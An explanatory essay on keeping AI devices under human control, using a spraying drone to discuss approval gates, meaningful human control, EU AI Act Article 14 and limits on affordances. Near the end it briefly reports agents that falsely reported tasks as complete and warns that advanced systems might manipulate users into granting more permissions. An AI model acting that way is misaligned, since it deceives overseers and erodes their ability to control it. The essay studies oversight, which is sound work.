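# Human control over AI devices: limiting what they can do and guaranteeing the limits

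## What an AI device puts out and what its outputs change

An AI device is a machine or program that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to turn what it senses into outputs. Examples include drones, insulin pumps whose software picks the dose, and software agents that buy goods online. An output is anything the device sends into the world: a movement, a dose, a message, a command, a recommendation or a decision. To control such a device, people need some say over which outputs it produces and good grounds for believing that any limits they set will hold. How much say they need and how good the grounds must be depend on what the outputs can change.

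### From sensor to environment

All AI devices work through much the same chain. Sensors take in something about the surroundings; a sensor can be a camera or a thermometer, but also a keyboard or a data feed. A program interprets the readings and chooses an output. An actuator, the part through which an output changes something, carries it out. At the far end lies the environment, which means everything outside the device that its outputs can change, including people, their legal position, their property and nature. (The electricity that computing uses is a separate subject.)

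*An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues, 2021) describes the chain as perception, reasoning and actuation, terms taken from a European expert group. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls the stages sensing, decision-making and intervention, and treats the chain as a loop because each new round of sensing picks up the effects of the last intervention. It also points out that no set of sensors captures everything, and that ideally the goal determines what the device measures. The drawback is that the goal of killing weeds requires a machine to detect weeds, but not a person standing nearby.

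For example, a drone might spray crops in a field that has a stream along one edge, with a neighbour's house and vegetable garden on the far bank. At each step, the drone reads its camera and position, and its program then sets how far to open the spray nozzle, where to fly, and whether to store the camera's image.

The nozzle and the rotors are physical actuators. Storing an image is a digital output that can intrude on the neighbour's privacy even though it moves nothing. Chassang and colleagues give an articulated arm as an example of a physical actuator and the activation or denial of a software function as an example of a digital one. They note that actuators can also produce legal effects for other people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also include data flows and digital spaces, along with tangible objects,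 among the environments that an AI system can influence.

Whether a device has a body only partly determines its risk. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2023) holds that only systems with a body can directly cause physical harm or damage property. But he also observes that vending machines and industrial robots carry very different risks, though both manipulate physical things. Among purely digital systems, he contrasts an assistant that reminds its user of birthdays with one that can buy products.

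Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, an early textbook on the science of control and communication, gives the word "directly" an exact sense. One variable has an immediate effect on another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes what the second does at the next step. If the first variable changes some third thing, which then changes the second, the effect arrives later, and Ashby calls it an ultimate effect. He adds that whether one variable immediately affects another can depend on the state the system is in. Opening the drone's nozzle over the middle of the field does nothing to the stream at the next step, but opening it above the bank puts chemicals in the water. A limit on opening the nozzle can therefore make sense near the stream and be pointless elsewhere.

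The drone can do harm both directly and indirectly. Spray that drifts across the water can directly damage the neighbour's vegetables and the health of anyone outside who breathes it. Spray that lands in the stream harms the fish directly and anyone who uses the water downstream indirectly. A stored photograph of the garden is an intrusion from the start, and it may do more damage months later if somebody passes it on.

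The EU's AI Act covers both direct and indirect harm. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, the Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" harms including death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. These categories cover the stream and the neighbour's health, property and privacy, although damage to a few lettuces is unlikely to count as serious.

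In draft guidelines on reporting serious AI incidents, the European Commission (2025) proposed that a malfunction causes a harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without the malfunction. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the example of an AI system that produces an incorrect medical analysis, which harms a patient only after a clinician acts on it. The incident is still reportable. This broad test suits reports made after the event, but it is less help to a designer, who has to decide beforehand how far down the chain of effects to look.

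### Why a powerful actuator raises the stakes

In a paper on classifying AI systems, Chassang and colleagues use these distinctions to argue that any AI program can go wrong, because its data are skewed or it processes them poorly, but that the resulting harm depends on what the program is connected to. The risk of mistakes and injustices is therefore greater when the device has an "important actuator", meaning one with large direct and indirect impacts on the environment, including human rights.

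If image-recognition software mistakes a shallow stream for a wet track, a drone that only makes maps will produce a wrong map, but the spraying drone can put pesticide in the water.

Chassang and colleagues draw two demands from this. Engineers must consider what guarantees their techniques offer that the program is robust, meaning that it keeps behaving acceptably under faults, disturbed inputs and unfamiliar conditions. Designers should shape the range of the device's outputs with the effects on the environment in mind, and so that people always keep control. Chassang and colleagues also want makers to test a device throughout its development and after it goes on sale, especially if its inputs change over time and it acts on its own. If important risks remain that makers cannot contain or reduce, Chassang and colleagues want them to keep the product off the market until they find an acceptable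 solution.

The premise about actuators is hard to dispute, but the demand about variety is imprecise. Chassang and colleagues do not define the variety of outputs, and designing it "in consideration of" effects could mean allowing fewer outputs or more. A drone that can only fly straight ahead and spray has very few outputs, but that also means it cannot swerve around a child in the field. They also do not specify what would count as a guarantee, or how much a person must be able to do to have control. Their study is conceptual and includes no experiments, so it gives designers a reason to think about output variety but no evidence about which design works best.

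### Counting the outputs

Ashby defines the variety of a set as the number of elements in it that an observer can tell apart. The base-2 logarithm of that number, which gives variety in bits, is often more convenient because numbers of choices that would be multiplied can then be added. A pack of 52 playing cards has a variety of 5.7 bits.

The drone's nozzle has 5 settings: shut, and four rates of flow. The drone has 9 movements, since it can hover or fly one step in any of eight directions. It can store the camera image or not, which makes 2 options. If it can combine these freely, it has

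5 × 9 × 2 = 90 outputs per step,

or about 6.5 bits (2.3 for the nozzle, 3.2 for movement and 1 for the camera). Real nozzles and rotors vary continuously, so a count like this always depends on how finely somebody has divided the scale.

An output limit is a rule or physical constraint that removes some outputs, either always or in stated conditions. Near the stream, the nozzle must stay shut and the drone may not store images, which leaves 1 × 9 × 1 = 9 outputs, or about 3.2 bits. Ashby calls any such reduction a constraint and measures its severity by how many possibilities it removes. His example is the British traffic light, whose three lamps could show eight combinations but show only four. The rule at the stream is much more severe, since it removes 81 of 90 outputs.

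The difference grows quickly with time. Over ten steps, the unrestricted drone can produce 90¹⁰ sequences of outputs, about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, and a computer examining a billion sequences per second would need some 1,100 years to check them all. Under the rule at the stream, there are 9¹⁰ sequences, about 3.5 billion, which the same computer could check in under four seconds. So even for a machine this simple, nobody can establish that it is safe by trying every possible sequence unless something first reduces their number.

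The count has two weaknesses as a measure of what people need to control. The first is that it depends on the observer, as Ashby stresses. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell one arm from the other sees only 36. Similarly, a farmer at the edge of the field may see whether the drone is spraying but not at what rate, and cannot see whether it is storing images. That farmer can distinguish only 18 outputs instead of 90, and cannot tell which ones affect the neighbour's privacy.

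The count also gives every output the same weight. A program that could print any block of five letters would have nearly 12 million outputs, hardly any of which could hurt anyone, while just one of the drone's 90 outputs could poison the stream. This is a good reason to tie the design of variety to effects, as Chassang and colleagues do, rather than simply ask for fewer outputs.

### What a device can do and what it will do

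A device rarely uses all the outputs its build allows. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do given its settings and its way of deciding. In their example of a thermostat and the heating system it governs, intrinsic variety includes how much heat the system can deliver and how often it can measure the temperature. Both matter, since a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless however powerful the boiler. If somebody has configured a strong boiler never to run at full power, the system's effective variety is smaller than its intrinsic variety. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a system's variety has to match the disturbances it meets, and Chin and colleagues apply this requirement to effective variety.

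On the drone, software that keeps the nozzle shut and blocks the storing of images near the stream lowers the effective variety there to 9 at most. It may be lower still if the program always flies the drone in straight rows and never uses most of the nine movements. The intrinsic variety remains 90 because the pump and the camera's memory are still on board. If the software fails or miscalculates the drone's position, all 81 forbidden outputs are available again. A manufacturer who built the drone with no means of storing images would reduce the intrinsic variety to 45, and no software error could restore the other 45 outputs. However, the farmer would then be unable to store pictures of diseased plants anywhere in the field.

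### Where the person stands

Neither kind of variety determines a person's role while the device runs. Engineers and lawyers commonly describe that role by the person's position relative to the loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the device needs their approval before an output takes effect. A person is on the loop if the device acts by itself while they watch and can step in. People are out of the loop if the device acts and nobody reviews its outputs as they occur. The farmer might approve each opening of the nozzle, watch from the edge of the field with a stop button, or leave the device running unattended.

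Whether an output is a recommendation or a decision depends on how people use it as well as on the program. Under the European Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system, software that proposes a candidate for a job produces a recommendation as long as people evaluate the proposal. If the employer applies the proposals automatically, they become decisions, even if the software has not changed. Schuett draws a similar line for regulators between systems that only make suggestions and systems that decide without human involvement.

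One device can combine several positions. The farmer might insist on approving any spraying within 20 metres of the stream, supervise the rest, and leave the steering entirely to the drone. Control can also pass back and forth between person and device during use. Chassang and colleagues mention aircraft, in which the pilot is in command in some circumstances and the piloting program takes the lead in others.

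These terms describe a person's role in a device's decisions, but someone can have the right role and still have little influence. For example, a farmer who approves every request without looking is still in the loop. People disagree about what else meaningful control requires. One account requires both that the device respond to relevant human reasons and that some suitable person understand the device and be able to answer for it.

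### Approaches to keeping control

Proposals for keeping a device like the drone under control differ in where they place the main safeguard. Some hold that people should decide what the device puts out, or at least be able to answer for it. Others limit the device's options in advance, as the rule at the stream does. Some engineers rely on checking each output as the device runs, or on proving beforehand that its outputs will be safe. In other designs, the device itself assesses how its outputs affect its surroundings and avoids damaging ones. Some researchers stress that a device must keep enough options to cope with the gusts, obstacles and faults it will meet.

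## What meaningful human control requires: two accounts

Two accounts of meaningful human control explain what is missing when a person approves everything without looking. The first requires a person to genuinely decide each serious output. In the second, control depends on how the device's behaviour relates to human reasons, so a device can be under control even when nobody is watching it.

### Why a person should decide each time

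The first account grew out of the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Since 2013, the British organisation Article 36 has argued that international law should require meaningful human control over each individual attack. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) explains that the idea rests on two premises. The first is that letting machines apply force with no human control is ethically and legally problematic. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer recommends it, without clearly understanding the situation, does not really control the attack, which is why the control must be "meaningful".

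Many states that had been less receptive to a ban welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control". Abbink and colleagues think it appealed to them because it allowed for some autonomous functions, made sense to people without technical knowledge, and did not require governments to define autonomy. Because the phrase is flexible, states can also agree to use it while disagreeing about what it requires.

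The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and urges governments to negotiate one from the text they have been drafting. The campaign also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It warns that, as talks focus more on compliance with international law, governments may play down the broader importance of human control. Legal compliance doesn't guarantee human control, since a weapon's attacks could all comply with the laws of war even if no human had decided to kill the people it killed.

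Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out the main objections to autonomous weapons. One, based on dignity, is that no machine should control a person's life and death, however advanced it is. Another is that robots of the near future cannot make the legal judgements that war requires. Attackers must tell combatants from civilians, keep force proportionate and use it only when militarily necessary. On a modern battlefield, they may also have to tell ordinary civilians from those who seem to have joined the armed resistance.

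The remaining objection is that if a weapon picks the wrong target, there may be nobody a court can fairly convict, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Naming a responsible person in advance does not close the gap if that person could not have known what the weapon would do.

Some of these arguments apply to other devices better than others. The argument from legal judgement weakens as devices improve, and Abbink and colleagues note that machines can already be faster and more accurate than people in some tasks and will never drive drunk. Better technology does not affect the argument from dignity, but that argument does not apply to a drone choosing which weeds to spray. Responsibility matters almost everywhere, since a neighbour whose vegetables are ruined wants somebody to answer for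 the damage. But this supports requiring a human decision on each output only if no other arrangement can provide a person able to answer, and defenders of the second account think another arrangement can.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) extends the first account to civilian devices, with more human control where the risk is higher. AI would enter data by itself, people would supervise it when it moderates online content, and people would make the final decision when it controls a surgical robot. This keeps the number of human decisions manageable, but somebody has to know beforehand which outputs carry serious risk.

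### Approval, veto and override

Designers can give a person a say over an output in three main ways, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With an approval gate, the person is in the loop, and the device produces no output unless the person approves it. With a veto window, the device announces its output and goes ahead after a set time unless somebody refuses. With an override, the person is on the loop and can stop, correct or reverse what the device has already begun.

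Suppose the drone needs to open its nozzle 40 times in a twenty-minute flight. With an approval gate, the farmer has to answer a request every 30 seconds on average, which leaves no time for other work. A veto window is less demanding, but a farmer who has lost the radio signal can't send a veto and so in effect consents to everything. An override demands the least, because the farmer has to act only when something goes wrong. But if the drone flies at 5 metres per second and the farmer needs three seconds to notice a mistake and press the button, the drone will travel 15 metres in that time, and any pesticide it sprays into the stream can't be recovered.

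This makes the approval gate the safest option for the nozzle. It would be a poor choice for an insulin pump whose user is asleep, because waiting for an answer could harm the user.

The debate about weapons includes much the same options. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that O'Connell and Asaro, two critics of autonomous weapons, want an operator to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini have proposed. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event, much as at an approval gate. Under "supervised autonomy", people monitor the weapon at all times and intervene when necessary, which amounts to an override. Under "boxed autonomy", a person confines the weapon to an operational box before the mission.

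Any of these arrangements can become a formality. To prevent that, the person needs time, information, understanding, authority and a working way to stop the device.

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* criticises the common military requirement that an operator merely be "in the kill chain". Such operators often have incomplete information and little time, and the way a system presents information can bias them. Gathering complete information would take a long time, which is why armies use AI to help. The farmer faces a smaller version of this problem. If the drone has mistaken the stream for a wet track and its request reads "wet track ahead, spray?", the farmer needs the camera image or a map to spot the error, and enough time to look at it.

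Understanding allows a person to recognise a failure. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, consider this ability indispensable to any kind of oversight. They give the example of language models that change the code of complex software. Even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will affect, so having one of them watch as the model makes changes achieves little, though automated tests may still catch errors.

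On authority, Liu and Xu hold that the system must let a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis correct it, and that the correction must take effect. An organisation can undermine this authority without changing the software, for example by reprimanding a farm worker for every refusal that slows the spraying.

A working way to stop a device requires a safe fallback output, which is what the device does when a person refuses its chosen output or when it cannot decide. Cutting the drone's power would stop the spraying, but the drone would fall and could hit someone below. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions if something fails. This fallback works only if someone is there to notice, so it would not work if the operator started using the car for deliveries with nobody inside.

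Under the first account, therefore, both the person and the device must meet demanding conditions, and only experiments can show how well people meet theirs over many hours. The account's main advantage is that anyone can check whether a gate exists and who gave the approval.

### Tracking and tracing

Roorda argues that commanders can keep enough control over an autonomous weapon without a human decision just before each attack, if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they send it out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who discuss this argument, agree that a person can control something from a distance and in advance. But they doubt that today's procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, the chance that the enemy could tamper with it, and much else.

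Their own account adapts a theory of moral responsibility that Fischer and Ravizza published in 1998. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires first that the mechanism producing the action respond to reasons, and second that it be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it, so the first condition fails. In a person acting under brainwashing, the mechanism may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's, so the second condition fails. By contrast, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because they knowingly adopted the coin as a way of deciding.

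Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI device as part of the mechanism through which people act. They turn the two conditions into tracking and tracing, and regard both as necessary for meaningful human control.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the people and the effects. "System" here covers the people and procedures around the device as well. To make "respond" precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks a fact P if two statements hold:

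- if P were true, the system would register P;
- if P were false, the system would not register P.

Both statements concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to establish them. One image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone that recognises the stream by the glint of sunlight might work well on every sunny day but fail under cloud.

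The system must track reasons as well as facts. If the farmer learns that birds are nesting in a hedge and decides to spare it, the drone's behaviour should change too. Designers can also help by changing the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control on a road where it never meets any.

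Tracing requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of the crash, but we can trace their responsibility back to the decision to drink.

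The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails because no one person has all the necessary understanding, even though the group does.

### Near and distant reasons

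Reasons for the same action can conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sort them by how close they are to the action. "Proximal" reasons are immediate and specific, such as an intention to brake now. "Distal" reasons are broader and longer-term, such as a plan to get home safely or the values behind traffic law.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, reports a rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose for self-driving cars. The car should follow the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive manually and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, her wish conflicts with the more distant reason of safety, so the car takes back control.

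If the farmer asked the drone to finish a row and the spray would reach the stream, the rule would stop the drone. But the rule ranks reasons by distance, and a more distant reason is not always more important. Suppose the neighbour waves for the drone to stop because a child has run into the field. Stopping conflicts with the farmer's more distant plan to treat all the fields by Friday, so under the rule as stated the drone would carry on. A designer could reply that the safety of children is an even more distant reason and overrides the plan, but the rule does not explain what to do when two distant reasons conflict.

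### From conditions to design

Tracking and tracing are abstract, and two later works try to turn them into something that engineers can use. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties:

1. The system has an explicit domain of use with moral as well as technical boundaries, and the device stays inside it. For the drone, the boundaries would cover where it ought not to fly, as well as the wind in which it cannot fly.
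2. People and device have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge. A farmer who thinks the drone can recognise people, when it can only recognise weeds, lacks such a picture.
3. The relevant people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the device's actions to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility, and people can inspect those links.

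The third property comes with a simple ordering, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from Flemisch and colleagues:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Final authority alone does not give anyone control. A driver may have the right to take over a car but have lost track of the traffic, and a manager may have the last word on hiring but merely approve the software's recommendations. This principle from the second account supports the conditions that the first account needs for its approval gate.

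Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth property demands more than the original tracing condition, because it requires records of the relevant human decisions. They arrived at all four properties by brainstorming across disciplines and illustrated them with two scenarios, an automated car and AI-based hiring. The scenarios show how the properties might apply, but they don't show whether devices with these properties do less harm.

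Calvert's framework is meant to show who can exert control and from where. It puts the device and its user at the centre, with any remote supervisor at the edge of this inner group. Designers, manufacturers, those who train users and the immediate surroundings come next, and regulators and society are furthest away. Control can improve close to the device, as the user or the software learns from experience, or from further away, when a manufacturer sends an update or a regulator changes a rule. One of Calvert's nine principles, which the original theory lacks, is redundancy, so that the failure of one safeguard does not leave the system without any.

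### Cases on which the accounts disagree

Suppose the drone needs the farmer's approval each time it opens the nozzle within 20 metres of the stream, but no rule stops it from storing images there. Each approval request shows the farmer a live picture, the wind speed and the distance to the water. The farmer has enough time, understands the drone's weaknesses and can refuse. Judged by its serious outputs, the drone satisfies the first account. Meanwhile, the camera stores a picture at every step, and many include a corner of the neighbour's garden. No single picture seems serious enough to need approval, but after a season the farmer has a detailed record of the neighbour's life outdoors. The neighbour's wish for privacy has no effect on what the drone does, so if that wish is a relevant reason, tracking fails.

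If a defender of the first account added image storage to the list of serious outputs, the farmer would have to approve hundreds of pictures, each harmless by itself. It would be more sensible to decide once, before the season, where the camera may record, which is already close to the second account.

The opposite case is a drone that works at dawn while the farmer is asleep. The nozzle reliably shuts near water and in strong wind, and if the farmer changes either limit, the drone follows the new one on its next flight. The farmer has studied the drone's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for any damage. This can satisfy both tracking and tracing, but it fails the first account because nobody decides on any individual spraying.

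Few people would insist that the device wake the farmer for approval before spraying a thistle, but many would insist on a human decision if the device were a weapon. The argument from dignity would support them even if the weapon tracked its commander's reasons perfectly. The first account therefore seems strongest when a device produces a small number of very grave outputs, and the second when it produces many minor ones.

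### Whose reasons, and which ones

The definition of tracking requires human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a self-driving car should follow traffic law and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not a particular driver's interpretation of them. The drone could track the reasons of the farmer, the neighbour, the manufacturer or the water authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that choosing among them is a moral and political decision. Two people who agree on every fact about the drone can therefore disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

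Another difficulty is that the reasons don't have to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who gains an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They hold that this weapon satisfies both conditions, since it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly culpable. This is a reasonable use of the word "control", but it means that a device can be under meaningful human control and still endanger everyone except its owner.

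Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account. According to Kozlovski, he argues that a system must track normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action, rather than motivating reasons, which are the ones people act on. This would rule out the commander's weapon. Kozlovski replies with the case of a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, intending to gamble away a child's college fund. The addict has no good reason to go, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse. One way out is to use Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' moral domain to stop the car from judging where passengers choose to go.

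Veluwenkamp himself raises a further problem with good reasons, which is that some of them are reasons for everyone. If the drone keeps the stream clean because clean water is good for everybody, its behaviour does not show whose reasons it is tracking, and so does not help to establish who is responsible. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) answer that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. For example, a supervisor has a particular reason to make time for students, even if education is good for everyone. Such reasons link the system's behaviour to a particular person again, but only where somebody has a suitable role, as Baum and colleagues concede. Their answer also leaves open how the system should treat the neighbour, whose role gives them no say over the drone.

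Reasons may also fail to settle what to do. Kozlovski, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, but calling them exactly equal would be odd. A farmer might similarly have good reasons to spray before the rain and good reasons to wait for the wind to drop. The drone has to do one or the other, and even perfect tracking of the farmer's reasons does not determine which. Kozlovski finds no adequate solution in Veluwenkamp's proposal or in the moral domain. In practice, the drone could send such choices to the farmer, which would bring back the approval gate for the cases where human judgement adds most.

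### Whether anyone can measure it

An approval gate leaves a record, but showing that a system tracks reasons is harder. The two conditional statements cover circumstances that have not occurred, and testers can try only a sample of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably the system must respond to reasons.

Tracing has proved easier to assess than tracking. Calvert describes a method for automated driving that scores how much meaningful control each person involved with the system can exert. He admits that the tracking condition is harder to capture in his framework, because somebody must first define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. Until they do, outsiders will find it hard to verify a manufacturer's claim that its device is under meaningful human control in the second sense.

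### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood take a more practical approach. They separate control from oversight, which laws and standards often confuse. Control uses technical or operational measures, before or during operation, to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of management and policy. It detects failures, repairs the damage or gives people incentives to avoid the next one. For example, the rule that shuts the nozzle near the stream is control, while a monthly review of the flight records is oversight.

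The boundary between oversight and control is not perfectly sharp. Manheim and Homewood class watching a device live as "active oversight", but a watcher who steps in is exercising control. They stress that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. A farmer who notices from the records that the drone has been spraying the bank has detected the problem, but this doesn't protect the fish until somebody changes the drone's settings.

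Control needs either clear definitions of what the device may do or a person who can judge its outputs in real time. Live oversight is impossible if the device acts faster than people can react, as a car engine's fuel injection does, and reviewing events afterwards is a poor substitute if nobody can undo the harm. Manheim and Homewood conclude that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible. They want developers to document each method they use, the risks it covers, the conditions it depends on and the ways it can fail. They also want developers to argue that the methods together are sufficient, which takes more than saying that there is a human in the loop.

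### Software agents

The difference between single outputs and patterns is especially important for software agents. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. The agent would be of little use if the leader had to approve each item. When it declines a meeting, the decision is easy to justify because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The leader would never have chosen this pattern and could not see it from any single refusal.

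Baum and colleagues' remedy is to make the leader's distant reasons explicit before the agent starts, in what they call a normative agenda. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a matter back to a person. The leader then inspects what the agent has done over time and revises the agenda. For this to work, the agenda has to include reasons and their exceptions as well as fixed rules, the records have to be readable enough for the leader to see patterns, and revisions have to reach the agent quickly and reliably.

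Baum and colleagues call all this "anticipatory oversight". In Manheim and Homewood's terms, though, setting limits beforehand is control, and only the later inspection is oversight.

They also argue that the leader must answer for what the agent does by explaining and justifying the agenda. The leader has this responsibility even without being at fault, because the leader had the opportunity to take precautions. This closes the responsibility gap without assuming that the leader foresaw every message.

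The proposal is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues do not test it on a working agent. They cite a study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked live agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. Such reports would mislead anyone who relied on them for inspection. Baum and colleagues think developers should not deploy a high-risk agent until they can meet the requirements for it. Even when the method works, some students may lose their supervision before anyone notices the pattern.

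### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

The article also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its outputs, and interpret those outputs correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it in a safe state with a button or something similar. The list covers information, understanding, authority and a working way to stop, but it does not mention time separately, though overseers can do little with these abilities without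 enough time.

The article sets stricter rules for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

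Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The article mostly resembles a weaker form of the first account. It gives people the means to override and stop a system but does not generally require them to decide each output. The two-person check is a full approval gate that requires approval from two people. The duty to enable overseers to understand the system also resembles the tracing condition, although the article does not require those overseers to accept moral responsibility for the system's effects.

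Baum and colleagues think that Article 14 can also accommodate the second account. In their reading, the "unexpected performance" that overseers must watch for can include a pattern across many actions, such as the refusals to students. But the article does not specify whose reasons a system should follow. A hiring system could satisfy the whole list while accurately applying an employer's bad criteria. Other rules, such as those against discrimination, would have to deal with that.

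## Limiting a device's options before it acts

Approval gates, vetoes and overrides work only if somebody is awake, informed and quick enough to use them. Limits set beforehand don't require anyone to supervise the device. If the farmer's drone has no memory for images, it can't keep pictures of the neighbour's garden, even when nobody is watching it. Supporters of control by design therefore want people to exercise most of their control before the device starts, by deciding which outputs it will have.

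### The case for deciding early

During a flight, the farmer has perhaps three seconds to notice that the nozzle is open in the wrong place, but there are months in the winter before to set the drone's limits. In that time the farmer can walk along the bank, read the pesticide label, ask the water authority how much pesticide the stream can tolerate and ask the neighbour where the camera may point. People whom the drone might harm can help set a limit, but they have no say in a decision made mid-flight. It is also clear afterwards who chose the limit and what they knew, which helps satisfy the tracing condition.

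A limit also works whatever the reason for the device's mistake. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, build a framework for preventing loss of control on this idea. They think that researchers do not yet understand well enough how a model's capabilities and inclinations contribute to such a loss. So they concentrate on three things that people outside the model can settle:

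- the deployment context, meaning what the system is for and where it operates;
- its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world;
- its permissions, meaning its authorisations to use them.

For an agent that buys goods, access to a company's payment card is an affordance, and authority to spend up to €200 is a permission. Stix and colleagues expect that AI systems would still malfunction occasionally even if researchers found a way to give them the right aims. A spending limit caps the loss whether the agent malfunctions or has the wrong aims.

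Limits make checking easier too, since they leave far fewer sequences of outputs to examine.

However, this approach depends on foresight. A farmer who set the drone's limits in January did not know that a fungus would spread along the bank in June. The drone can tell harmful spraying from useful spraying only by features that somebody thought of in advance, so any limit strict enough to prevent harm will sometimes block spraying that would have done good.

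A decision made calmly does not always stay in force, either. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems wider affordances and permissions, and warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. The farmer, two days behind with the spraying and with rain on the way, could undo in a minute the limits that took all winter to work out. A limit therefore needs a second rule about who may change it and when.

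### Kinds of limit

The simplest limit is to leave out an actuator or tool. Stix and colleagues suggest asking whether the task requires an affordance, then considering every action it would make possible. Identifying all those actions is harder than it looks. A company may give a software agent an email tool to answer customers, but the same tool lets it write to anyone, attach any file it can open and make promises in the company's name. If the agent can only save drafts, none of this can happen until a person presses "send".

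If a device does need an actuator, its designers can limit how the device uses it. An insulin pump can have a maximum single dose, which limits the harm from one bad decision, and a maximum hourly rate, which gives the user time to notice a problem. A virtual fence keeps a drone inside a field, and a timetable can stop it from spraying while bees are foraging. A cap on the number of actions limits how many mistakes a device can make. A shopping agent limited to five orders a day of at most €200 each can waste no more than €1,000 before somebody checks the account the next morning.

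Other limits depend on the situation. The drone might keep its nozzle shut whenever the wind exceeds 4 metres per second. This blocks fewer useful outputs than a permanent ban would, but it relies on a wind sensor, and designers have to decide what happens if the sensor fails. A drone that treats a missing reading as high wind loses some spraying time, but this is much safer than treating it as calm air, which would remove the limit when nobody knows whether it is needed.

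A cumulative budget limits small outputs that add up, which caps on single outputs do not. If a drone's nozzle can be open or shut at each of ten steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. A budget of three openings leaves 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 of them, even though the drone can open its nozzle at any step until it has done so three times. Because the budget restricts sequences of actions, the device has to record what it has already done.

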